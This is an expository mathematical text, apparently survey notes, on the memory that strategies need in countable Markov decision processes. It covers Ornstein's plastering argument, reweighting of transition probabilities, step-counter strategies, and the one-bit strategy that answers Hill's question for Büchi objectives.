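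The proof, as Kiefer and colleagues present it, fixes a starting state s in a finitely branching process and takes any strategy, with any amount of memory, that wins from s with probability at least the value minus ε/2. Every winning run reaches the target after finitely many steps, so for some n the strategy reaches the target within n steps with probability at least the value minus ε. Only finitely many states are reachable within n steps. Keeping only these states and counting every run that leaves them as lost gives a finite process, which has an optimal MD strategy. This strategy wins from s with probability at least the value minus ε, so it is ε-optimal from s.

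If a controlled state has infinitely many successors, we can replace it with a ladder of new states. On rung i, the controller either moves to the i-th successor or climbs to rung i+1. An MD strategy either always leaves the ladder at the same rung, which corresponds to choosing one successor in the original state, or climbs forever and loses. A similar construction works for random states.

We now have a good MD strategy for each starting state, but these strategies may conflict. On the original ladder, a controller that starts at rung 6 or higher can climb one rung, then step off and win with probability at least 127/128. But if it makes the first move of this plan at every rung, it climbs forever and wins with probability 0.

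Ornstein's solution is to fix moves on larger and larger parts of the state space, a technique now known as plastering. We list the states as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and deal with s_i in round i, allowing a loss of ε_i. By the first part of the proof, there is an MD strategy σ that respects all the moves fixed so far and is ε_i²-optimal from s_i. Since σ may do badly from other states, we fix its moves only in G, the set of states from which σ wins with probability at least the current value minus ε_i.

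This has two consequences:

- **The fixed moves are good enough for s_i.** When σ leaves G, it enters a state where it falls short of the value by more than ε_i. Its expected shortfall from s_i is at most ε_i², so it leaves G with probability at most ε_i. For example, if ε_i = 0.1, the shortfall from s_i is at most 0.01, but leaving G with probability 0.2 would already cost more than 0.02. The fixed moves alone therefore reach the target from s_i with probability at least the current value minus ε_i + ε_i².
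- **No state loses more than ε_i of its value.** The controller can follow any earlier strategy until the run enters G and then switch to σ, which is within ε_i of the value there.

Finally, we choose ε_i = ε/2^(i+1). For ε = 0.04, the allowed losses are 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, which sum to 0.02. Each state s_i loses less than 0.02 of its value in the rounds before its own. In its own round it loses at most ε_i + ε_i², which is also less than 0.02. Later rounds cannot change the moves that already take it to the target. After all the rounds, every controlled state has a fixed move, and the total loss from any starting state is less than 0.04.

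On the ladder, the first round might use a strategy that climbs to rung 14 and exits there, but climbs forever if it starts any higher. The set G then contains rungs 1 to 14 but no higher ones. A later round might fix the moves on rungs 15 to 20, with an exit at rung 20. The final strategy has infinitely many exits, so it does well from every rung.

The proof deals with the states one by one, so they must be countable. Kiefer and colleagues point out, and Ornstein proved, that when there are uncountably many states, there may be no single MD strategy that is ε-optimal for all of them. According to *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024), the results for countable processes do not carry over to games in which an opponent makes some of the choices.

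### Safety with finite branching

For safety, always moving to a successor of largest value is optimal in a finitely branching process, although the same rule failed on the ladder. Suppose the process cannot leave the forbidden set once it has entered, so that every forbidden state has value 0. The value of a controlled state is the supremum of its successors' values. Since there are only finitely many successors, one of them attains this supremum, and moving to it does not lower the value.

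This MD strategy is optimal from every state. Controlled moves preserve the value and random moves preserve it on average, so the expected value after n steps equals the value v of the starting state. This expected value is at most the probability that the run is still safe, because values are at most 1 and are 0 in the forbidden set. The probability of still being safe after n steps is therefore at least v for every n, and so is its limit, the probability of staying safe forever.

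The rule works for safety but fails for reachability because a run that never reaches the forbidden set wins a safety objective, while a run that never reaches the target loses a reachability objective. A controller avoiding a forbidden set can therefore put off a risk forever and still win. With infinite branching, there may be no successor of largest value, and even ε-optimal safety strategies can then need a step counter.

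### Transience

Transience is impossible in a finite process, because every run visits some state infinitely often. In an infinite process, whether it is possible can depend on the exact probabilities. Suppose the gambler receives a new stake of 1 after each ruin and wins each round with probability p. If p is at most 1/2, the gambler is ruined infinitely often with probability 1, so Transience has probability 0. If p is above 1/2, the gambler's wealth tends to infinity with probability 1, so Transience has probability 1.

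*Transience in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2021) shows that an optimal strategy may not exist, even with finite branching. Its example changes the ordinary ladder, where climbing forever is optimal because it never repeats a state. On the new ladder, a controller that stays moves up or down one rung with probability 1/2 each. This random walk returns to every rung infinitely often, so staying forever loses. Leaving at rung i leads to an endless path of new states with probability 1 − 1/2^i, and to a dead end otherwise. The controller can wait until the walk reaches an arbitrarily high rung before leaving, so the value is 1, but no strategy attains it.

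They also prove that every countable process has a single MD strategy that is ε-optimal for Transience from all states, even with infinite branching. They first find an ε-optimal strategy with one bit of memory, then remove the bit by turning the problem into one of minimising cost.

The first step is needed because a strategy that achieves Transience may still have an infinite expected number of visits to a state. Suppose the controller can stay in a state or leave it forever, and tosses a fair coin in each round i = 1, 2, 3, …. It leaves on heads and stays for 2^i more steps on tails. It leaves with probability 1, but the expected number of visits is at least 1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + 1/8 · 8 + ⋯, which is infinite.

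With one bit of memory, the expected number of visits to a state is finite if Transience has positive probability from that state in both memory modes. This is because the probability of returning to the state in the same mode is some r below 1, so the probability of returning n times is at most r^n. States where the one-bit strategy has zero probability of Transience in both modes are called *bad*, and the proof turns them into dead ends. In any other state, if Transience has positive probability in only one mode, the controller switches to that mode.

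The next step assigns every state a penalty, which is added to a running total on each visit. Number the states from 1, and let R(s) be the expected number of visits to s under the one-bit strategy. If s is the i-th state and is not bad, its penalty is 1/(2^i · R(s)), or 1 if the strategy never visits it. Under this strategy, these states add at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1 to the expected total. Bad states have a much higher penalty, but the expected total is still finite.

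In a finitely branching process, some MD strategy minimises the expected total cost. Under this strategy, the probability of infinitely many visits to any given state that is not bad is 0, because each visit adds the same positive cost and the total would be infinite. The only other way to lose is to enter a bad state, and the high cost of entering one limits the probability of doing so.

For example, suppose the value is 0.9 and ε is 0.02. The proof uses a one-bit strategy that is 0.01-optimal, so it enters a bad state with probability at most 0.11. With a penalty of 101/0.11, or about 918, for bad states, its expected total penalty is at most 101 + 1 = 102. The MD strategy that minimizes this total also stays within 102, so it enters a bad state with probability at most 102/918, or about 0.111. It therefore achieves Transience with probability at least about 0.889, above the required 0.88.

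The proof again handles infinite branching by replacing each controlled state that has infinitely many successors with a ladder. This ladder needs random up and down moves, because climbing an ordinary one forever would count as a win. A generalised form of plastering then combines the strategies for different starting states. This form of plastering works for any shift-invariant objective that has ε-optimal MD strategies from each state separately.

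### Winning with probability 1

Ornstein's theorem also gives MD strategies that reach a target with probability 1 whenever this is possible. Let S₀ be the set of states from which some strategy reaches the target with probability 1. Such a strategy can never enter a state outside S₀, so we can delete all other states and the moves that lead to them. Every remaining state has value 1. By Ornstein's theorem with ε = 1/2, some MD strategy reaches the target with probability at least 1/2 from every state in S₀.

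This strategy wins with probability 1. By Lévy's theorem, also used in Gimbert's proof, the probability of winning given the history so far tends to 0 on almost every losing run. Under this strategy, this probability never falls below 1/2, so losing runs have probability 0. The argument does not apply to the rungs of the ladder, because they are not in S₀ even though they have value 1. A run that leaves the ladder may enter the dead end, where the probability of winning is 0.

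The result extends to Büchi objectives. Suppose the controller wants to visit a set F infinitely often, and we keep only the states from which some strategy does this with probability 1. From each of these states the controller can reach F with probability 1, so a single MD strategy reaches F with probability 1 from all of them. After each visit to F, the run is still in one of these states, so the same strategy brings it back with probability 1. The run therefore visits F infinitely often with probability 1.

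This argument works only because returning to F carries no risk. Infinitely many small risks can add up to certain failure, and ε-optimal Büchi strategies can need a step counter and one extra bit.

### From certain wins to optimal strategies

An optimal strategy may win with probability below 1, so the argument above does not directly apply. Kiefer and colleagues handle this case by changing the process's transition probabilities so that optimal strategies win with probability 1 in the new process.

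Let v(s) be the value of state s for a shift-invariant objective. If a strategy is optimal from the start and the run reaches a state t, the strategy must win with probability exactly v(t) from t on. If it won with a lower probability, the controller could switch to a better strategy at t, and by shift-invariance this would increase the overall probability of winning. So an optimal strategy never moves to a successor of lower value, and every state it visits has an optimal strategy.

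The new process keeps only the states that have an optimal strategy and a positive value, and only those controlled moves that preserve the value. If the original probability of a random move from s to t is p, the new probability is

p · v(t)/v(s)

The new probabilities add up to 1, because v(s) is the average of the successors' values.

Suppose a random state leads to a state of value 0.8 or a state of value 0.2, each with probability 1/2, so its own value is 0.5. In the new process, the probabilities of these moves are 0.5 · 0.8/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.5 · 0.2/0.5 = 0.2. Under an optimal strategy in the original process, these are the probabilities of the two moves given that the run wins. The controller wins through the state of value 0.8 with probability 0.4 and through the state of value 0.2 with probability 0.1, so 80% of winning runs go through the state of value 0.8.

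Along a finite path, all the intermediate values cancel. The new probability of a path from s to t is the original probability times v(t)/v(s). This makes it possible to translate strategies in both directions:

- A strategy that is optimal from s in the original process wins with probability 1 in the new one, because the new probabilities are the original ones conditional on winning.
- Since v(t) is at most 1, the original probability of any path from s is at least v(s) times its new probability. The same inequality holds for every set of runs, including the set of winning runs. A strategy that wins with probability 1 in the new process therefore wins with probability at least v(s) in the original, so it is optimal.

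An MD strategy remains MD under this translation, so for any shift-invariant objective it is enough to show that whenever some strategy wins with probability 1, an MD strategy does too. This was shown above for Büchi objectives. Every countable process, even an infinitely branching one, therefore has a single MD strategy that is optimal for a given Büchi objective from every state that has an optimal strategy. Reachability and safety are special cases once the process cannot leave the target or forbidden set.

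The result for reachability also follows from older work on expected rewards. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, credits David Blackwell with proving that if a countable process with positive rewards has an optimal strategy, it has a memoryless optimal strategy. Reachability corresponds to a single reward of 1 for entering the target. Orkin extended Blackwell's result to a large class of uncountable state spaces. If an optimal strategy exists in such a space, then for any probability distribution over starting states, some memoryless strategy is optimal from all of them except a set of probability 0.

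Kiefer and colleagues later extended the reweighting construction to states that have no optimal strategy. The new process keeps each controlled move from s to a state t of lower value, but the move now leads to a dead end with probability 1 − v(t)/v(s). On the ladder, a run that steps off at rung i immediately hits the dead end with probability 1/2^i and is otherwise certain to reach the target. Every state of positive value in the original process has value 1 in the new one. A strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε from every such state s in the new process wins from s with probability at least (1 − ε) · v(s) in the original. For Transience, this gives an MD strategy with the same kind of guarantee as Ornstein's stronger theorem.

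### Co-Büchi and the colours 0, 1 and 2

For a co-Büchi objective, call the states that a run may visit only finitely often *bad*. Minimising the probability of ever visiting another bad state can fail, as an example by Kiefer and colleagues shows. In round n, the run reaches a safe haven with probability 1/2^n and otherwise enters a bad state. The controller then either goes on to round n + 1 or returns to round 1 through another bad state. Always going on minimises the probability of visiting another bad state, but the run then reaches the haven with probability 1 − (1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 ⋯), which is about 0.71. If the controller instead always returns to round 1, the run has a chance of 1/2 each time, so it reaches the haven with probability 1 after finitely many visits to bad states.

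If the process is finitely branching, an MD strategy that combines safety with reachability is enough. The *safety level* of a state is the highest probability of staying out of bad states forever from there, counting the state itself. When some strategy achieves the co-Büchi objective with probability 1 from every state, the controller uses the optimal safety strategy in states with a safety level of at least 1/3. Elsewhere, it uses an MD strategy that with probability 1 reaches a state with a safety level of at least 2/3.

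The proof has three steps:

1. **Fixing the safety moves does no harm.** From every state, some strategy still wins with probability 1. The controller can follow a strategy that wins in the original process until the safety level is at least 1/3, and then switch to the safety strategy. If the run enters a bad state after all, the controller starts again. Each attempt has a chance of at least 1/3 of being the last.
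2. **The level 2/3 is reachable with probability 1.** While the safety level is below 2/3, every strategy has a chance of more than 1/3 of entering a bad state, and a chance of at least 1/6 of doing so within some finite number of steps. A run that stayed below this level forever would face this risk infinitely often and visit infinitely many bad states with probability 1. A winning strategy must therefore reach the level 2/3, and by Ornstein's theorem an MD strategy can do the same.
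3. **From the level 2/3, the run has a good chance of staying safe.** Let x be the probability that the safety level never again falls below 1/3. If it does fall below 1/3, the chance of staying safe from then on is less than 1/3. So 2/3 is at most x + (1 − x)/3, which means that x is at least 1/2.

Each time the run reaches the level 2/3, it therefore has a probability of at least 1/2 of never visiting a bad state again. If it does visit one, it returns to this level with probability 1. So with probability 1, the run eventually stops visiting bad states. The gap between the two levels is essential because with a single threshold, the run could drop below it again almost immediately.

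In the haven example, only the haven has a safety level of at least 2/3. The controller can return to round 1 after each failure, which gives the strategy that wins with probability 1.

Kiefer and colleagues use levels closer to 1 to obtain MD strategies that are ε-optimal from every state, even where winning with probability 1 is impossible. For ε = 0.06, their levels are 0.99 and 0.9997. Fixing the safety moves lowers the probability of winning by at most 0.01, and using an MD strategy to reach the higher level lowers it by at most another 0.02. Once the higher level is reached, the safety level falls below 0.99 with probability at most 0.03.

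The proof for winning with probability 1 also works for parity objectives with the colours 0, 1 and 2. A run wins if it visits colour 2 infinitely often or eventually visits only colour 0. The safety strategy now tries to stay in colour 0 forever. Outside the states with a safety level of at least 1/3, the controller aims for either a state of colour 2 or a safety level of at least 2/3. If the run reaches the level 2/3 infinitely often, it eventually stays in colour 0 with probability 1. Otherwise, it must visit colour 2 infinitely often, so it wins in either case.

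Reweighting then extends this result from winning with probability 1 to optimal strategies. In every finitely branching process, a single MD strategy is optimal for such an objective from every state that has an optimal strategy. The result fails for the colours 1, 2 and 3, for which even winning with probability 1 can require infinite memory.

Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020) show in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* that, without finite branching, a step counter is necessary and sufficient in the cases of safety, co-Büchi and colours 0, 1 and 2 where MD strategies were enough only because branching was finite. But no counter is needed if the process is *universally transient*, meaning that every strategy achieves Transience with probability 1. Kiefer and colleagues prove that the expected number of visits to each state then has a finite bound that holds for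 all strategies. The controller can therefore accept a small fixed loss of value at each state and still keep the total loss below ε. All acyclic processes are universally transient, including those that record the step count in the state.

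## The step counter: what counting steps adds

In an infinitely branching process, a controller that only has to avoid one forbidden state can need infinite memory. A step counter is enough, because it lets the controller take smaller and smaller risks whose sum stays finite.

### A choice with no safest move

The standard example has one controlled state s, with moves numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Move i leads to a random state, from which the run enters a forbidden state t with probability 1/2^i and otherwise returns to s. A run that enters t stays there. The objective is safety, so a run wins if it never enters t. Kiefer and colleagues take this example from a 2011 book chapter by Antonín Kučera.

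Every move carries some risk, so no strategy wins with probability 1. But for every move there is a safer one, and the controller can make the total risk as small as it likes. Suppose it picks move i + 3 on the i-th visit to s. The risks are then 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on, which sum to 1/8, and the probability of staying safe forever is

15/16 · 31/32 · 63/64 ⋯ ≈ 0.880

If the controller picks move i + 10 instead, the risks sum to 1/1024, so it stays safe with probability above 0.999. The value of s is therefore 1.

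These strategies depend on the number of visits to s, which a step counter is enough to determine. Each return to s takes two steps, so the i-th visit happens at step 2(i − 1). A controller that is in s after n steps can therefore pick move n/2 + 4, which gives moves 4, 5, 6 at steps 0, 2, 4, and so on.

### Finite memory wins with probability 0

Suppose a strategy has finitely many memory modes and may randomise its moves and its memory updates. Let p_m be the probability that the run enters t before returning to s, given that the controller is in mode m when the run arrives at s. This is an average of the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, weighted by the probabilities with which the controller picks the moves, so p_m is positive. Since there are finitely many modes, the smallest p_m, called p, is also positive. Each round carries a risk of at least p, whatever happened earlier, so the probability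 of surviving n rounds is at most (1 − p)^n, which tends to 0.

Always choosing a very safe move only delays the loss. A controller that always picks move 20 has a risk of about one in a million per round, so it survives a million rounds with probability 0.39 and ten million with probability 0.00007. Randomising over all the moves does not prevent the loss either. If the controller picks move i with probability 1/2^i on every visit, the risk per round is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ⋯ = 1/3. Other distributions have a lower risk, but the risk is still positive and the same in every round.

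The argument fails with infinitely many modes because infinitely many positive numbers can have infimum 0. The step-counter strategy has a different risk at every visit, and these risks tend to 0 fast enough that their sum is finite.

Kiefer and colleagues found in 2017 that no set of colours makes finite memory both necessary and sufficient for parity objectives. For each set, either MD strategies suffice, or there is a process in which every finite-memory strategy wins with probability 0 although other strategies win with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to it.

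The example depends on infinite branching. If a ladder of new states replaced the infinite choice, as in the proof of Ornstein's theorem, the controller could win without memory by climbing the ladder forever and never entering t. To rule this out, the objective would have to require infinitely many returns to s, which would make it a Büchi objective instead of a safety objective. For parity objectives with no limit on the colours, Kiefer and colleagues rule it out by giving the rungs an extra colour that makes endless climbing lose, so their result for general parity objectives is the same with and without finite branching. No such extra colour is available with only the colours 0 and 1.

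### The co-Büchi version

Now suppose that t leads back to s instead of trapping the run, and that a run wins if it visits t only finitely often. The controller can then win with probability 1 by picking move i on the i-th visit to s. The expected number of visits to t is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1, and because this expectation is finite, the number of visits is finite with probability 1.

Every finite-memory strategy still wins with probability 0. Each round passes through t with probability at least p, where p is the same smallest risk as before. From any point in the run, the probability of avoiding t for n more rounds is at most (1 − p)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows. The run therefore visits t infinitely often with probability 1.

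In this version, the step count no longer determines how often the run has visited s, because a round takes three steps if it passes through t and two otherwise. At step 6, for example, the run may be at its third or fourth visit to s. The controller does not need the exact number, because it can pick move n + 1 whenever the run is in s after n steps. At least 2(i − 1) steps have passed by the i-th visit, so the risk at that visit is at most 1/2^(2i−1). The expected number of visits to t is then at most 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ⋯ = 2/3, and the controller again wins with probability 1.

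The safety version has no optimal strategy. Whenever a safety objective does have one, it also has an optimal MD strategy. An optimal safety strategy never makes a move that lowers the value, so it has no risks to spread out over time. The co-Büchi version has optimal strategies, but they all need infinite memory. A run can still win after visiting t, and every move from s preserves the value of 1. Only the infinite sequence of moves determines whether the run wins.

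### Giving each state its own share of the loss

A step counter is enough for ε-optimal safety in every countable process. Kiefer and colleagues prove this by writing the step count into the state, which makes the process acyclic. They then show that for every acyclic process with a safety objective and every ε between 0 and 1, a single memoryless deterministic (MD) strategy wins from every state with probability at least (1 − ε) times that state's value.

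For the proof, suppose again that a run cannot leave the forbidden set, so that forbidden states have value 0. Number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the controlled state with number i, the controller picks a successor whose value is at least

(1 − ε/2^i) · (value of the current state)

Such a successor exists even if none has the largest value, because some successors come as close to the supremum as the controller likes.

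Now consider how the value of the current state changes during a run. A random move preserves it on average. A controlled move in state i multiplies it by at least 1 − ε/2^i. In an acyclic process, a run visits each state at most once, so each of these factors applies at most once. The product of all the factors is at least

1 − (ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + ⋯) = 1 − ε

The expected value after n steps is therefore at least (1 − ε) · v, where v is the value of the starting state. As in the finitely branching case, this implies that the run stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε) · v.

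The proof needs acyclicity only to ensure that no state uses its share of the loss twice. In the original example, s is one state with one share, but an MD strategy that picks move 4 there incurs a loss of 1/16 on every visit, so the losses sum to infinity. Writing the step count into the state splits s into the copies (s, 0), (s, 2), (s, 4) and so on. If ε is 1/8 and we number these copies 1, 2, 3, …, their shares are 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, …, and the least cautious moves within these shares are 4, 5, 6, …. These moves make up the strategy that stays safe with probability 0.880.

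The lemma covers all states (s, 0) together, so a single deterministic Markov strategy is ε-optimal from every starting state of the original process.

### From safety to co-Büchi and the colours 0, 1 and 2

For finitely branching processes, the co-Büchi proof combined an optimal safety strategy with an MD strategy for reachability. An infinitely branching process may have no optimal safety strategy, so Kiefer and colleagues use an MD safety strategy that is within a small margin of optimal, and add the same margin to the level the controller has to reach.

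The previous section's example for ε = 0.06 used the levels 0.99 and 0.9997. By the lemma, an acyclic process has an MD safety strategy that is within 0.0001 of the best possible from every state. The controller uses this strategy in states where the strategy stays safe with probability at least 0.99. Elsewhere, it heads for a state where the best possible probability of staying safe is at least 0.9998, because the strategy attains at least 0.9997 there. The rest of the argument is the same, and the total loss is still at most 0.06.

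When the step count is included in the state, this result implies that deterministic Markov strategies suffice for ε-optimal play for co-Büchi objectives in all countable processes, and that a single such strategy is ε-optimal from every starting state.

The proof for optimal strategies with the colours 0, 1 and 2 needs a similar change. Reweighting the transition probabilities again reduces the question to winning with probability 1. This step may remove states and moves but never adds any, so an acyclic process stays acyclic. The controller then uses the levels 1/3 and 2/3 as in the finitely branching case, but with a safety strategy that is only within, for example, 0.1 of the best. It aims for a state of colour 2 or a state where the best possible probability of staying in colour 0 forever is at least 0.77. From a state of the second kind, the safety strategy stays in colour 0 forever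 with probability at least 0.67, which is above the required 2/3. This gives a single deterministic Markov strategy that is optimal from every state that has an optimal strategy. The result covers co-Büchi objectives, which use only the colours 0 and 1.

The following table lists what the controller needs in the worst case.

| Objective | Strategy | Infinite branching | Finite branching |
|---|---|---|---|
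| Safety | ε-optimal | Step counter | MD |
| Safety | Optimal, if one exists | MD | MD |
| Co-Büchi | ε-optimal | Step counter | MD |
| Co-Büchi | Optimal, if one exists | Step counter | MD |
| Colours 0, 1 and 2 | Optimal, if one exists | Step counter | MD |

The table omits ε-optimal strategies for parity objectives with colours 0, 1 and 2. These include Büchi objectives, for which a step counter alone is not enough, even with finite branching.

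### Caution, events and growing memory

In the safety example, the controller uses the step counter only to decide how cautious its next move should be. It doesn't need to remember any past event, because every time the run returns to s, it has the same moves with the same risks, regardless of what happened before. There is also no deadline, so the count doesn't measure how much time is left. In the matching game from the first section, by contrast, the controller has to remember the result of a coin toss.

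Since the count only controls the level of caution, safety does not require an exact count. Suppose the controller sees only d, the number of binary digits in the step count. At most 2^d steps have the same d. If the controller gives up at most a fraction ε/4^d of the value at each of them, the total loss is at most

2 · ε/4 + 4 · ε/16 + 8 · ε/64 + ⋯ = ε

This works for safety in every countable process, but it fails in the timing game from the first section. In that game, the choice numbers with d binary digits form a block, such as 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the controller has to play b at the first choice of each block and a at the rest. A controller that sees only d plays b with the same probability throughout a block. It then gets each block of two or more choices right with probability at most 1/4, so it wins the infinite game with probability 0.

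A strategy can also count visits instead of steps. A *tracking* strategy chooses its move based on the current state and the number of earlier visits to that state. Hill (1979), in *On the existence of good Markov strategies*, studied gambling problems with finitely many states, where a state may offer infinitely many gambles. The safety example has this form, with s and t as its only states. Hill proved that if the payoff is invariant under shifts and permutations, all such problems have both ε-optimal Markov strategies and ε-optimal tracking strategies, although memoryless strategies can fail completely.

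An unbounded counter can still be useless if it counts the wrong events. Suppose that in the co-Büchi version, the controller sees only the number of earlier visits to t. It can become more cautious after every visit, for example by picking move j + 1 after j visits. But its risk per round stays the same until the next visit, so that visit is certain to happen. The count therefore tends to infinity, and the controller loses with probability 1 even though its moves keep getting safer. Every strategy based on this count loses with probability 1, even with finite memory added. For each value of the count, there are only finitely many modes, so the risk per round has a positive minimum until the count changes.

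A reward counter can have this defect. If each visit to t has reward −1 and all other rewards are 0, the running total is minus the number of visits to t, so it doesn't help the controller. A step counter rises at every step, so the controller can use it to reduce its risk during a long safe stretch.

In *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, Bose and Ibsen-Jensen (2024) studied games without chance moves, played against an opponent on infinite graphs. With finite branching, they found that a step counter, in some cases with one extra bit, suffices for three objectives based on the lim sup of the mean or total payoff. But for certain objectives based on the lim inf of the total payoff, a step counter is not enough, even with any finite amount of extra memory.

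## One bit more than a step counter: visiting a set infinitely often

A controller may need a step counter and one extra bit to come within ε of the value for a Büchi objective. It uses the counter to keep its risks small enough and the bit to record whether it has reached the goal recently. The same memory is enough for every parity objective, however many colours it has. Optimal Büchi strategies, when they exist, need no memory because they never make a move that lowers the value.

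### Hill's question

A small change to the previous section's safety example shows that finite memory is not enough. Let s be the goal, and let move i return to s with probability 1 − 1/2^i and otherwise lose for good. Finite-memory strategies win with probability 0 for the same reason as before, while a controller with a step counter can pick safer and safer moves. Finite branching makes no difference this time, because a controller that climbs a ladder forever never returns to s.

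In 1979 Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough, that is, whether every countable process with a Büchi objective has ε-optimal Markov strategies. Hill had a proof for processes with finitely many controlled states, even if those states offer infinitely many moves. Hill and Pestien (1987) proved that good Markov strategies exist in all countable processes for lim inf rewards, which cover co-Büchi objectives, and for nearly all the classical expected payoffs. A Büchi objective depends on a lim sup instead. If goal states have reward 1 and all others 0, a run wins when the lim sup of its rewards is 1. This case was still open in 1999, when Hill's *Goal problems in gambling theory* listed it first among unsolved problems.

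### When each option needs many tries

One of Hill's examples has a single controlled state s, where the controller picks an option i. With probability 1/2^i the run visits the goal and returns to s, with probability 1/3^i it loses for good, and otherwise it goes straight back to s. Options with larger i are more cautious and offer better odds, because a goal visit is (3/2)^i times as likely as a loss. This ratio is 1.5 for option 1 and about 58 for option 10.

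The controller has to become more cautious over time, but not too fast. If it tries each option once, the expected number of goal visits is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1, so the number of visits is finite with probability 1 and the controller loses. Trying each option at most N times, for any fixed N, fails for the same reason.

Trying option i exactly 2^i times works. If the run survives, each block of tries brings one expected goal visit or slightly more, and at least one visit with probability above 0.63. The run therefore visits the goal infinitely often. The expected number of losses is at most

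2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ⋯ = 2

and the probability of never losing is about 0.11. A later start improves this.

A round takes three steps if the run visits the goal and two otherwise, so a step counter does not determine the exact number of tries. But the controller can reserve 3·2^i steps for option i, which allows between 2^i and 1.5·2^i tries. If it starts with option 16, the expected number of losses is below 0.007.

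The controller can plan this schedule in advance because every round offers the same options with the same odds. A step counter is not enough when the controller's choice must depend on whether it has already reached the goal.

### A chain of trees

In 2019, Kiefer and colleagues answered Hill's question with a process that has value 1 but in which every Markov strategy wins with probability 0. *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2026) gives the journal version of the proof.

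The run passes a sequence of trees T¹, T², T³, …, which have green goal states at the bottom. It enters Tⁿ with probability 1/n and otherwise skips it. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ is infinite, the run enters infinitely many trees.

A tree of height 0 is a single green state. A tree of height k contains two trees of height k − 1, which the run reaches one after the other. Before each of these subtrees, with probability 0.7, the controller gets an offer to enter it. If no offer comes or the controller declines, the run skips the subtree. If the controller accepts, the run goes to a red state, where it makes a *red move* with probability 1/(n² + 1) and otherwise enters the subtree. Here n is the height of the whole tree. A red move leads to an infinite chain without green states, so the controller loses.

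To reach a green state in Tⁿ, the controller has to accept n offers, one at each level. Tⁿ has 2ⁿ green states, but the objective only requires the run to visit infinitely many green states overall, so one in each of infinitely many trees is enough. Visiting more in the same tree adds risk without benefit.

### What the bit achieves

The one-bit strategy accepts every offer in a tree until it reaches a green state. It then sets its bit and declines every offer until it has left the tree. At the next tree it clears the bit.

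To see how often this succeeds, ignore the red moves for a moment and let u_k be the probability that the strategy sees no green state in a tree of height k. Each of the two subtrees fails to produce one if no offer comes or if the subtree itself produces none, so

u_k = (0.3 + 0.7·u_(k−1))², with u_0 = 0

These numbers increase towards 9/49, or about 0.18, so the strategy reaches a green state with probability at least 0.81 in every tree it enters. The sum of 0.81/n over all n is infinite, and the trees are independent, so the run visits green states in infinitely many trees with probability 1.

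Now consider the red states that the strategy passes. At each level, it gets an offer for the first subtree with probability 0.7 and accepts it. The probability that it has still seen no green state when it comes to the second subtree is at most 0.3 + 0.7·9/49 = 3/7. The expected number of subtrees it enters is therefore at most

0.7·(1 + 3/7) = 1

So each level adds at most one red state on average, and the whole tree Tⁿ adds at most n. Each red state carries a risk of 1/(n² + 1), and the controller enters the tree with probability 1/n, so the risk from Tⁿ is at most 1/(n² + 1). If the controller declines all offers in the first 100 trees, the remaining risks sum to less than 1/100, and it wins with probability above 0.99. Because the risks have a finite sum, declining all offers in more trees brings this probability as close to 1 as desired, so the value of the process is 1.

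### Why memoryless strategies fail

A memoryless controller makes the same choice at the second subtree whether or not it saw a green state in the first. If it accepts every offer, it passes about 2,900 red states on average in T²⁰, with a risk of 1/401 at each. As n grows, the probability of a red move in Tⁿ tends to about 0.82, and the sum of 0.82/n is infinite, so this controller is certain to lose.

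A more careful controller might accept each offer with probability 5/7, so that it enters each subtree with probability 5/7·0.7 = 1/2. It then enters one subtree per level on average and passes n red states in Tⁿ, about as many as the bound for the one-bit strategy. But if g is its chance of seeing a green state in a tree of height k − 1, its chance in a tree of height k is

1 − (1 − g/2)² = g − g²/4

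The controller's chance of visiting a green state in Tⁿ is therefore at most 4/(n + 4). For T¹⁰⁰ this is less than 0.04, compared with at least 0.81 for the one-bit strategy. The controller still visits one green state in T¹⁰⁰ on average, but these visits are concentrated in a few runs, and a run that visits any green state there visits at least 26 on average. Over the whole process, the expected number of trees in which this controller visits a green state is at most about 2.1, so it visits green states only finitely often.

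Kiefer and colleagues prove that no compromise works. For a given memoryless strategy, which may randomise, they define two probabilities for a run that enters Tⁿ:

- t_n is the probability of seeing at least one green state in the tree and making no red move there.
- d_n is the probability of making a red move in the tree.

Their main lemma bounds the probability of surviving the tree:

1 − d_n ≤ (1 − 1/(n² + 1))^(t_n·n²/30)

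A controller that succeeds with probability t_n therefore runs at least as much risk as if it passed t_n·n²/30 red states for certain. The proof is by induction on subtree height. Without memory, the controller's play in the second subtree is independent of what happened in the first, so the survival probability of a tree is a product of one factor for each subtree. For height k, the induction uses the slightly larger exponent (t + t²/2)·k²/30, where t is the success probability of that subtree. After some estimates, the induction step reduces to a certain square being nonnegative.

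Since (1 − 1/(n² + 1))^(n²) is at most e^(−1/2), the lemma gives

d_n ≥ 1 − e^(−t_n/60) ≥ t_n/120 ≥ 0.008·t_n

The rest of the proof uses the argument about infinitely many small risks from the first section. To have any chance of never making a red move, the controller must keep the sum of d_n/n finite. By the inequality, the sum of t_n/n is then finite too. This second sum is the expected number of trees in which the run visits a green state and makes no red move, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many such trees. Winning requires infinitely many, so the controller wins with probability 0.

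Any probability strictly between 1/2 and 1 would work in place of 0.7. If offers always came, a memoryless controller could accept exactly one at each level and reach a single green state after n red states. If they came with probability 1/2 or less, even a controller that accepted every offer would visit green states only finitely often, so no strategy could win.

### Making the step counter useless

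In the process described so far, a step counter might replace the bit. A run that goes through a subtree reaches the next offer later than a run that skips it, so the strategy can use the arrival time to tell whether the run has been in a subtree and may therefore have seen a green state.

To remove this information, Kiefer and colleagues make the shorter routes longer. They define the depth of a state as the length of the longest path to it from the start. They then replace each move from a state at depth d to one at depth d′ with a chain of d′ − d steps through states that are not green. All paths to a given state now have the same length, so skipping a subtree takes exactly as long as the longest route through it.

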